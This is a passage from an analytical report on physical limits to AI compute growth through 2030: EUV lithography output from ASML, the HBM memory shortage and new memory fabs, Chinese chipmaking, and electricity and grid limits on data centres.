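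But machines are getting faster, which Patel deliberately left out to keep the calculation simple. ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) describes a model rated at 260 wafers an hour, 13% faster than the current one and due in small numbers in 2027. ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own, and demand for these was the main reason its service and upgrade revenue beat its forecast by €400 million in the third quarter of 2026. *ASML hits 1,000-watt EUV milestone to boost chip production by 50%* (Gülen, 2026) reports that a stronger light source should raise the rating to 330 wafers an hour by 2030. But chipmakers would have to fit the new light source to every machine to reach the 300 gigawatts in the table, and many machines will be a decade old by then.

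The number of EUV passes per gigawatt will also change as chip designs change. TSMC's main 3-nanometre process uses far fewer EUV layers than its first version did, so engineers can sometimes design around the limit. EUV use is rising in memory, where ASML says the newest DRAM needs more layers.

Even the full 200 gigawatts a year would not sustain the current growth in AI hardware. Suppose that between 2025 and 2030 the number of EUV machines grows 2.5-fold, AI's share of them rises from about 22% to 100%, and chips do 30% more computing per watt each year, about the historical rate. Multiplying the three gives the growth in yearly additions of computing power:

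2.5 × 4.4 × 3.7 ≈ 41-fold

Additions have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, which would compound to 98-fold over five years. On these assumptions, growth would have to slow to about 2.1-fold a year even if AI chips used every EUV pass, and to about 1.8-fold if they used half.

### Why ASML cannot simply triple its output

An EUV machine costs $300 million to $400 million, so the 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity cost about $1.2 billion. Patel puts the cost of that gigawatt at about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay much more for EUV machines without adding much to their total costs. Akimitsu makes the same point about the whole AI supply chain, arguing that the danger is losing an input altogether rather than paying more for it. Higher prices give ASML a reason to expand, but making more parts for the machines would still take time.

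One difficulty is the light source, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego. It drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser, so that the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The light then reflects off a series of Carl Zeiss mirrors. Each machine has about 18 of them, Patel says, coated with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in a coating or a curve can ruin the pattern. Sixty machines need about 1,100 mirrors, which is too few for mass production but a lot for a craft workshop. Tripling the number of machines would take more than 3,000 mirrors a year.

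The separate stages that carry the mask and the wafer add to the problem. They accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration due to gravity, yet each layer has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometres, so each part has to be even more accurate.

Few people can make the optics for ASML's lithography machines. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on them, all highly specialised. Patel also says that ASML has more than 10,000 suppliers. Any of them can hold up a machine, and many have been cautious about expanding.

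ASML has still grown faster than Patel expected. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines that year, over 50% more than it shipped in 2025. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, two years before Patel expected it to pass 100.

By October ASML's chief executive was saying that two increases of 30% would not meet customers' demand, and that the company was looking for ways to add more in 2028 and beyond. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and even 2030, and ASML had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. The shortage of EUV machines may therefore begin in 2027, a year or two earlier than Patel predicted, although a lack of cleanroom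 space will limit TSMC at the same time.

Company targets are not a reliable guide to deliveries. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* describes an earlier plan for capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, but ASML expected to ship only 65 in 2026.

A crash programme to build lithography machines would add more to chip output later in the 2030s than in 2030. Suppose ASML follows its plan to 2028 and then delivers 200 machines in each of the next two years, about three times its 2026 output. About 935 machines would then be in use in 2030, and the ceiling would be about 270 gigawatts a year. That is only a third higher than Patel's figure, because most of those machines would have been delivered before 2029.

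ASML also makes newer High-NA machines, which print finer patterns and are not included in the 65. Intel already uses them in production, while Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030, so High-NA will probably add little to AI chip output this decade.

### Why Enverus expects 25 gigawatts

Enverus also starts from EUV machines but reaches a much lower figure. Its base case is that the industry will make 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35.

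Most of the difference from Patel's ceiling comes from AI's share of the machines, which Enverus expects to rise only to about 30% in 2030. 30% of Patel's 200 gigawatts is 60 gigawatts. Kearl, who also wrote the Enverus report, argues in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand* that other industries have already committed the existing machines to their own products, so AI has to grow mainly through new machines.

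That leaves a gap between 25 and 60 gigawatts. Enverus treats packaging and memory as further limits. It may also expect fewer machines or count power differently, for example by leaving out the power used by the rest of the server.

The base case of 25 gigawatts in 2030 looks too low. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the chips sold in 2026 will draw about 27 gigawatts at the efficiency of a GB200. Patel estimates that the United States alone will add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. On either figure, the base case would mean that production hardly grew for four years, while ASML and TSMC were expanding as fast as they could. A narrower definition of a gigawatt could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

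Enverus' assumption about AI's share also fits poorly with the trend at 3 nanometres, where AI was on course to take most of the wafers from phone makers within two years. The comparison isn't exact, because phone makers are moving to 2-nanometre chips, which also need EUV, so they will keep some of the EUV passes. Patel said that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs, although his firm's figures showed phone makers still using 437,000 3-nanometre wafers. AI's share of EUV passes could well be above 30% by 2030. At 50%, Patel's arithmetic gives 100 gigawatts a year.

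Samsung, Intel and Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk is building in Texas, could relieve the pressure on TSMC. But they all buy EUV machines from ASML, whose expansion plan already allows for Terafab, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. More chipmakers would therefore add cleanroom space without increasing the number of EUV machines.

### Older factories

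Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. They use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that ASML makes in larger numbers, and print the finest layers in several exposures. If EUV machines run short, AI companies could have new chips designed for older factories that use DUV.

Patel's interviewer argued that older factories could add to the supply of AI chips. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and a B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. Part of this threefold gain came from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7-nanometre chip. If the world has about as much 7-nanometre capacity as 3-nanometre capacity, perhaps 150,000 wafers a month, the older factories might add 50 to 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

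That estimate looks high. At 150,000 a month, the factories would make 1.8 million wafers a year, enough for about 33 gigawatts at Patel's rate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. Each gigawatt would also do less computing, because older chips use more power for the same work.

Patel objected that comparing arithmetic speeds understates how far behind the older chips would be. DeepSeek ran one of its models on 160 GPUs at a time. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second inside a chip, but at only about one terabyte per second between chips in the same rack and about a tenth of that between racks. Smaller transistors put more computing on each chip, so less data has to move between chips. Patel said that Blackwell chips had about 20 times the performance of Hopper chips, the H100's generation, when running DeepSeek and Kimi models at 100 tokens per second, although their arithmetic was only two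 to three times faster.

But this example partly supports the other side. As Patel acknowledged, Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of manufacturing process, so the twentyfold gain came from design and networking rather than smaller transistors. Engineers could bring some of these improvements to a 7-nanometre chip. Patel replied that others would not carry over, and that any advance in packaging would help 3-nanometre chips too.

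Memory also limits how much older chips could help. In Patel's calculation, about 0.9 million of the 2 million EUV passes are for DRAM and the 5-nanometre wafers. Even if 7-nanometre chips replaced every 3-nanometre one with no loss of performance, the same EUV machines could support only a little over twice as many gigawatts. In practice, the older chips would need more packages for the same computing power.

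Patel thought AI companies might turn to 7-nanometre chips if they became desperate enough for compute. So far chipmakers have preferred newer processes, and in July 2026 ASML said its customers were trying to add a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nanometres because of AI demand. Older factories are therefore more likely to provide a modest reserve of capacity than a way around the EUV limit. They would be most useful if compute prices stayed so high that buyers could ignore the extra electricity older chips use.

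### Chinese chipmaking

China already relies on 7-nanometre production because it cannot buy EUV machines. Its factories use DUV machines from ASML, which expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. Huawei makes up for some of the disadvantage with packaging, for example by joining two processor dies in one of its Ascend chips.

Patel expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, without foreign parts. He guessed that it might build around 100 a year by then, but called this a shot in the dark. ASML makes hundreds a year now. That many Chinese machines would let China expand its 7-nanometre output even if foreign governments cut off its imports, but the chips would have the same weaknesses as other chips made with older processes.

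Patel thinks China will have working EUV machines by 2030 but will not yet be able to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. If China got its first usable machine in 2030 and needed as long, it would reach mass production between 2035 and 2037. China could be quicker, since its engineers know that the method works and the government is willing to spend heavily, but it would also have to develop its own suppliers of mirrors, light sources and stages.

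Chinese factories are therefore unlikely to add much to the world's EUV capacity before the mid-2030s, though they could matter much more over ten years. Patel said that if AI takes longer to develop than many in the industry expect, and American investment in data centres earns poor returns, he saw no reason why China could not catch up and eventually produce more chips than the United States and its allies.

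## Memory chips and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

AI hardware uses more wafers for memory than for processors. Patel estimates that each gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 170,000 DRAM wafers, or about three for every 3-nanometre wafer. At that rate, adding 20 gigawatts in a year would take about 3.4 million DRAM wafers.

### Why models need so much memory

While an accelerator runs a language model, its memory has to hold the model's parameters, also called weights. It also has to hold the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token in the conversation so far. Without the cache, the chip would have to recompute those results for each new token. For one conversation and 16-bit numbers, Patel and Singh give its size as:

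cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

For each token, the model stores a "key" and a "value" in every key-value head of every layer. A head is one of the parallel units a layer uses to draw on earlier text. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes for each 16-bit number, every token adds about 330 kilobytes of memory (2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes).

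| Model | Weights | Cache at 4,000 tokens | Cache at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 350 GB | 19.3 GB | 618 GB |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.4 GB | 2.1 GB | 68.7 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 GB | 0.5 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 1.3 GB | 42.9 GB |

The last column shows how the cache grows with text length, although GPT-3 and some of the other models could not handle texts that long. This growth matters most for agents, which work with long texts.

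Memory capacity limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and the weights of Llama 3 70B fill nearly all of it, leaving almost no room for conversations. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so it could hold the same weights and three conversations of 128,000 tokens.

Bandwidth limits how fast each user gets an answer, because the chip reads the weights again for every token. Eight stacks of the newest HBM deliver about 20 terabytes a second, so reading the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B takes 7 milliseconds and the chip can generate about 140 tokens a second for one user. The chip can use each read of the weights for many users, but it has to read each user's cache separately.

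### How manufacturers make HBM

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. To make HBM, manufacturers print billions of these capacitors on each die, as for ordinary DRAM, but also etch thousands of holes through the silicon and fill them with metal to make vertical wires. They grind the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres, cut it into dies, and stack 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die that passes data to the processor. They then test the stack and send it for packaging.

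The vertical wires allow a very wide connection. According to Patel, a stack of HBM4, the generation used with Rubin, has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second:

2,048 × 10 billion ÷ 8 ≈ 2.5 terabytes per second

The stack takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of the processor's edge. DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in PCs and servers, would fit only 64 to 128 lines in the same space and deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less than the stack.

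This speed requires more wafer area per bit. A wafer of HBM holds only a quarter to a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The wires and extra circuits take up space on every die, and stacking adds waste because one bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 dies had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, only about 89% of stacks would work.

A B300's 288 gigabytes of HBM use as much wafer area as 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 70 to 100 new iPhones with about 12 gigabytes each.

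Patel's interviewer asked whether accelerators could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM and run more slowly, since an agent working alone for hours doesn't need instant answers. Patel replied that most of the processor would then sit idle, waiting for data. He also doubted that customers would accept slow models. He said that even with HBM, Anthropic could probably offer Opus 4.6 at half the speed for a quarter or a fifth of the price, but it doesn't because people with valuable work want it done sooner. His argument about customers is weaker for bulk work, such as processing large archives overnight, where a low price may matter more than speed.

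### How AI demand squeezes phones and computers

In March 2026, consumer devices still accounted for more than half of memory demand, by Patel's estimate. AI companies could therefore get more memory by outbidding phone and PC makers, but each extra gigabyte of HBM would leave other buyers with three or four fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

Patel said the price phone makers paid for DRAM had roughly tripled, from $3–4 a gigabyte to about $12. That added about $100 to the cost of an iPhone, and more expensive flash storage brought the increase to about $150. Apple can absorb some of this or pass it on, but makers of cheap phones have thinner margins, and memory is a larger part of their costs. Patel's analysts in Asia saw Xiaomi and Oppo cutting their low-end and mid-range volumes by half. His firm projected that world smartphone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million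 in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027.

A fall in phone sales frees less memory than expected from those numbers, because most of the lost sales are of cheap models with less memory. If 300 million fewer phones with 6 gigabytes each were sold, the wafer area saved would be enough for the HBM in about 1.8 million B300s. That is more than three times the number Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025. Manufacturers would still need extra equipment to turn those wafers into HBM, although AI servers also use a lot of ordinary DRAM, which doesn't need that equipment.

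Later in the year, Micron's consumer business earned an 88% margin and was the company's only unit to ship less memory than in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reported a gross margin of 87% for the whole company, on quarterly revenue that had almost quintupled in a year. When ordinary DRAM is this profitable, manufacturers have less reason to convert more of their lines to HBM.

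### Memory's share of the cost of a chip

Epoch AI estimated how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on parts for their AI chips in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. It multiplied the cost of each part by the number of chips produced.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
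| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase, mainly because each chip carried more memory. The B300, for example, has twice as much as the H200.

The rise in memory's share is probably real. If HBM's cost is the only uncertain one, memory's share rose from between 48% and 56% to between 60% and 67%. The ranges would overlap only if Epoch AI was wrong about every component at once, in the direction least favourable to this conclusion.

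These percentages cover the cost of making the chip but not the rest of the server, the data centre or the chip designer's profit, so memory is a much smaller part of what a buyer pays. Patel's firm estimated memory at about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026, or about $180 billion out of $600 billion. That figure also includes ordinary memory, and Patel noted that part of the money is Nvidia's mark-up.

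HBM overtook packaging as the main limit during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). New US export controls closed the large Chinese market at the end of 2024, but the four American designers soon took up the HBM that would have gone there. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

Customers are also signing unusually long contracts. SK Hynix, which had 58% of HBM revenue in early 2026, has agreements with 14 large buyers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements typically run for five years, with prices that follow the market within an agreed range, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

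### The new factories

Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and could not fund new fabs when they needed to start them. Patel says they built almost nothing for three to four years. In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps and so need large caches. According to Patel, memory prices took about a year to reflect this demand, and manufacturers took another three to six months to begin building. He expected no meaningful new fab space before late 2027 or 2028.

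The table gives the published dates for several of the largest projects. Dates after November 2026 are plans.

| Project | Announced | First clean room | First volume output | Full output, or end of planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | April 2024 | October 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 (original plan) | End of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab | July 2024 | February 2027 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | End of 2030 |
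| SK Hynix Indiana, HBM packaging | 2024 | Second half of 2028 | Third quarter of 2029 | – |
| SK Hynix Yongin, second fab | August 2026 | June 2029 | 2029 | October 2031 |
| SK Hynix Yongin, all four fabs | New schedule June 2026 | – | – | Buildings complete by 2033 |
| Samsung Yongin, first fab | New date July 2026 | – | 2029 | – |
| Micron, fab bought in Taiwan | By March 2026 | Existing building | – | – |

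M15X is the fastest of the new-build projects. Construction began in April 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Invests 103 Trillion Won Over 5 Years*. SK Hynix opened the clean room 18 months later, ahead of plan (Star News Korea, 2026), and expects to run it at full capacity by the end of 2026. But the project was fairly small, and the site was next to existing SK Hynix factories.

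The first Yongin fab is much larger than M15X. It has six clean rooms, according to Argus, and Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won* describes it as equivalent to six M15X lines, so each clean room should add about as much capacity as one M15X. The first volume wafers are due in the fourth quarter of 2027 (이, 2026, *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*). Only part of the fab will produce them, because the second phase of the building will not be finished until June 2028.

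In June 2026 SK Hynix announced that it would complete all four Yongin fabs by 2033 instead of 2045, as part of a 1,100 trillion won plan for three Korean sites (Song, 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*). The change mostly affects the later fabs, so it will help with the current shortage less than a 12-year acceleration suggests. The first clean room moved forward by only three months, from May 2027 to February 2027. SK Hynix warned that even the faster schedule would not be enough to meet AI demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

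Equipping a finished building also takes years. SK Hynix plans to keep installing equipment for about four years after the first clean room opens at the first fab, and for more than two years at the second. If the fourth fab follows the same pattern, Yongin will reach full output between 2035 and 2037, about a decade after the June announcement. Samsung's investment plan for its Korean sites runs to 2040.

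The Indiana project will be a packaging line for HBM4E, the next version of HBM4. It needs dies from a fab elsewhere, so it will add no DRAM wafers. Micron saved construction time by buying a fab from a Taiwanese company that makes older chips, though it will have to re-equip the building for DRAM.

The South Korean government hopes to shorten the wait by speeding up building approvals and infrastructure, according to Wang (2026) in *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years*. This could help the later fabs most. Construction of the second Yongin fab will not start until July 2027, although the power and water supply it needs to begin operating was already 99% complete in August 2026, according to Song (2026) in *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*.

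### How long the shortage could last

SK Hynix gives the longest forecast. On 27 August 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said the shortage would last through the end of 2030. He saw no clear signs of a downturn and was not worried about the years after 2030 either, according to The Korea Times' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The company repeated the forecast in October, explaining that the newest processes are difficult and new fabs take a long time to build.

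SK Hynix benefits if people believe its forecast that the memory shortage will last until 2030. A customer who expects four more years of scarcity will accept worse terms on a five-year contract. Investors also needed reassurance. Despite a third-quarter operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), the company's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak on fears of slower AI spending, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

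SK Hynix's spending plans are more cautious than its forecast. Its finance chief said in October that the company would put up the buildings early but open clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires (정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*). Equipment is a large part of the cost of a fab, so the company can stop before spending most of the money.

The International Energy Agency expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, according to Patel and Singh, and Epoch AI expected the same in May 2026. *Micron Blew Past Estimates* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028, and that its chief executive cannot see when the shortage will end. Micron's outlook is compatible with the other two forecasts, which give only the earliest date they expect the shortage to end.

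A rough calculation shows how much 2030 depends on demand. The research firm Omdia, whose forecast SK Hynix cited when it announced its August investments, expects demand for DRAM to grow by 19% a year from 2025 to 2030. If this refers to bits, demand will rise 2.4-fold. Suppose that HBM goes from 5% to 20% of all DRAM bits, that each bit of HBM takes 3.5 times the area of an ordinary bit, and that manufacturers fit 10% more bits of either kind on a wafer each year:

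average area per bit in 2025 = 0.95 + 0.05 × 3.5 = 1.125

average area per bit in 2030 = 0.80 + 0.20 × 3.5 = 1.5

growth in wafers = 2.4 × (1.5 ÷ 1.125) ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ 2.0

Manufacturers would have to double their wafer output in five years, which means raising it by about 15% a year. That is hard after several years of adding almost no capacity, but it looks possible once the new fabs open. For the shortage to last through 2030, demand would probably have to grow faster than Omdia expects. SK Hynix expects something like this from AI. It forecasts that investment in AI data centres will grow from $466 billion in 2025 to $3.4 trillion in 2030, or nearly 50% a year.

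The shortage therefore seems likely to last through 2028 unless AI spending falls, since few of the new fabs will produce much before then. The claim about 2030 is much less certain, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) already warns that overcapacity could follow later.

### What could ease the limit sooner

Taller stacks will not do much to ease the shortage, because going from 12 dies to 16 puts a third more memory in the same space beside the processor but also uses a third more dies. To get more memory from each wafer, manufacturers have to fit more bits on each die, and SK Hynix's finance chief said that increasing output this way was becoming harder. Chip designers are also using up the gains by putting more memory on each GPU. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra will have about 1 terabyte per GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, about 3.5 times as much as the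 B300.

New DRAM designs could increase supply more, but later. Today's memory cell takes up about 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. Manufacturers plan to move to 4F², which in principle fits 50% more cells in the same area. After that they hope to make 3D DRAM, which stacks cells in many layers within a single die and would greatly increase the number of bits from each EUV pass. Patel thinks 3D DRAM is very likely to arrive, at the end of this decade or early in the next. Manufacturers would have to replace much of the equipment in existing fabs, which could reduce output during the changeover.

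Chinese manufacturers could add supply sooner. Their lack of EUV machines matters less for memory than for processors, because older generations of DRAM can be made without them. CXMT, the largest Chinese DRAM maker, already sells ordinary memory. If phone and PC makers bought more of it, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could use more of their own wafers for HBM. Chinese HBM would mainly help Chinese developers, who lost access to foreign supplies. Trade restrictions could block both routes, and it is unclear how quickly Chinese output can grow.

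Changes to the models can take effect fastest, since they need no new factory. In Llama 2 7B, each head has its own keys and values, while in Llama 3 8B, four heads share each set. The newer model is slightly larger, but its cache is a quarter of the size, as the table of cache sizes shows. DeepSeek compresses keys and values further, which Patel and Singh say reduces the cache to about a tenth of its size in the original design, with similar or better quality. Developers can also store weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which would reduce Llama 3 70B from 140 gigabytes to 35.

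Memory is in short supply even though developers already use most of these methods. Some popular designs also increase the need for memory. Mixture-of-experts models activate only part of the model for each token but still have to keep all of it in memory. When a smaller cache frees memory, developers can use it to offer longer texts or run more agents on the same chips. Halving memory use would let existing hardware do more work at once, but it might not reduce orders for new memory.

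## Data centres and electricity

A data centre takes less time to build than a chip factory, but the power lines that feed it can take twice as long as the data centre itself. The usual measure of a site's size is IT power, the most electricity its computing hardware can draw. To estimate a site's total power, Epoch AI normally adds 20% for cooling and electrical losses at sites run by large cloud companies and 40% at other sites.

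### What a site needs before the chips can run

A developer first looks for land near a high-voltage line or a gas pipeline, preferably both. It then needs building permits, and air-pollution permits if it plans to burn gas on site. Patel considers the air permits a real difficulty but says a company can avoid much of the red tape by building in Texas. SpaceXAI had more trouble in Memphis and ended up building a power plant across the state border to supply its Colossus sites.

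Electricity reaches the data centre at high voltage. Transformers lower it, and other equipment distributes the power to the racks. GPUs use about 40% of the electricity, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and a single AI rack can give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. The site's power demand can also jump by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth the changes.

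The grid connection is usually the slowest part of a data-centre project. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives two to three years for building a data centre. O'Sullivan's *Data centers and AI* (2026), citing the IEA's November *World Energy Outlook*, reports that a new high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long as a data centre. The fastest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

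| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| Fitting out a finished building with racks and networking | about 5 months |
| Fastest large AI sites, from empty land to first operation | under 2 years |
| Typical data centre | 2–3 years |
| Large new gas or solar supply, from the decision to expand | 3–5 years |
| High-voltage line or substation | about 4–6 years |

Developers therefore either look for sites that already have a strong grid connection or generate their own power. They also open large sites in stages. Colossus 2 had no chips running in early September 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it had 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October and 560,000 by April 2026.

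### The largest sites

In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which it built for Anthropic, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking of the two sites is uncertain because Epoch AI often infers a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

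Colossus 2 still does more computing than New Carlisle because its chips are more efficient. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The largest planned sites are all in the United States.

| Site | Main users | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | OpenAI, Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
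| New Carlisle | Anthropic | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled about every seven months, from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The record for power has doubled only every ten months. More efficient chips explain the difference:

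growth in computing ÷ growth in power = 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4 per year

This matches Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. The seven-month doubling time is uncertain, however, because it is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI varied their sizes and opening dates within plausible errors, it ranged from about five to ten months.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, and Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, but doubling every seven months would give about 5 million by then.

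The power capacity of the largest data centre also looks set to grow more slowly. An increase from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts to Fairwater's 2,263 by the second quarter of 2028 would be a doubling about every 16 months instead of every ten. Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, so a site that has not yet been started could still exceed these projections if it is built quickly. Companies can also link several campuses for one training run, though this is uncommon.

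### How much electricity data centres will use

In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). The 2030 total would be around 3% of world electricity demand, and average power would rise from about 55 to 108 gigawatts. The IEA's November outlook still projected that demand would double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), and O'Sullivan gives the outlook's 2030 figure as about 1,000 terawatt-hours.

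The November outlook also projects 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, with more than three-quarters of it for AI. This is about twice the projected increase in average power use, because data centres rarely run at full capacity. Experts told Epoch AI in 2024 that data centres typically used 40–50% of their capacity. If developers are short of compute and use their chips more heavily, electricity use will be higher than the agency projects.

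Even so, the capacity forecast looks low. If AI gets 90 gigawatts over five years, the average is 18 gigawatts a year, but Patel expects the United States alone to add about 20 in 2026. The agency also expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030, growing about 25% a year, although it grew 50% in 2025. The agency says shortages of equipment, chips and grid connections make faster growth less likely in the near term, and sees more room for growth after 2030.

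Earlier forecasts were too low as well. In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that American data centres might have about 30 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030, and expected power to limit AI before chip production did. By the end of 2025 the world already had about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity, most of it in the United States. That December, Epoch AI's researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

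### The dispute over American power

Patel thinks the United States can find enough electricity because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle gas plants, the most efficient kind, and together they can produce about 60 gigawatts a year for all customers. But developers can also use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, diesel-type engines that run on gas, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. The cloud company Nebius is using ship engines at a data centre for Microsoft in New Jersey. Patel's firm tracks 16 makers of gas-powered equipment, which together have hundreds of gigawatts of orders from data centres. The firm expects about half of new data-centre capacity at the end of the decade to run on power generated on site.

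These alternatives cost more. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and the alternatives can cost as much as $3,500. But an H100 needs only about 1.8 kilowatts, including cooling and losses, so the dearer equipment adds about $3,600 per chip. Spread over five years of constant use, that comes to:

$3,600 ÷ 43,800 hours ≈ $0.08 per hour

Some developers have paid up to $2.40 an hour to rent an H100, so they can easily afford this. On-site plants also need spare generators to be reliable, and the IEA estimates that owners must build 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs. At 70%, the extra cost would be about 18 cents an hour before fuel, which is still small compared with the rent.

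The existing grid also has spare capacity, because utilities build it for the hottest days of summer and part of it sits idle for most of the year. Patel argues that data centres could use about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, if batteries and backup plants covered those peaks, though the rules would make this hard. This would be a one-time gain, and it would be used up in about three years if the country added 50 gigawatts of IT power a year, plus 25% for cooling and losses.

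Most objections to on-site power concern delays. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and Patel's interviewer said Musk had found waiting times beyond 2030 for some turbine blades. The IEA doubts that on-site power is a faster way to supply data centres at scale. It found that only about a fifth of planned on-site gas projects in the United States had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is at most about a quarter of the 120 gigawatts in its November outlook, and far below the share Patel expects.

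Orders and applications overstate what companies will build, because developers often plan more sites than they need. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many will never open, but the proposals still make it harder for grid operators to plan.

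Local opposition is growing as well. Residents worry about electricity prices and the environment, and utilities sometimes object. When Amazon wanted to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the arrangement would not cover its share of grid costs. The IEA suggests connecting data centres sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain.

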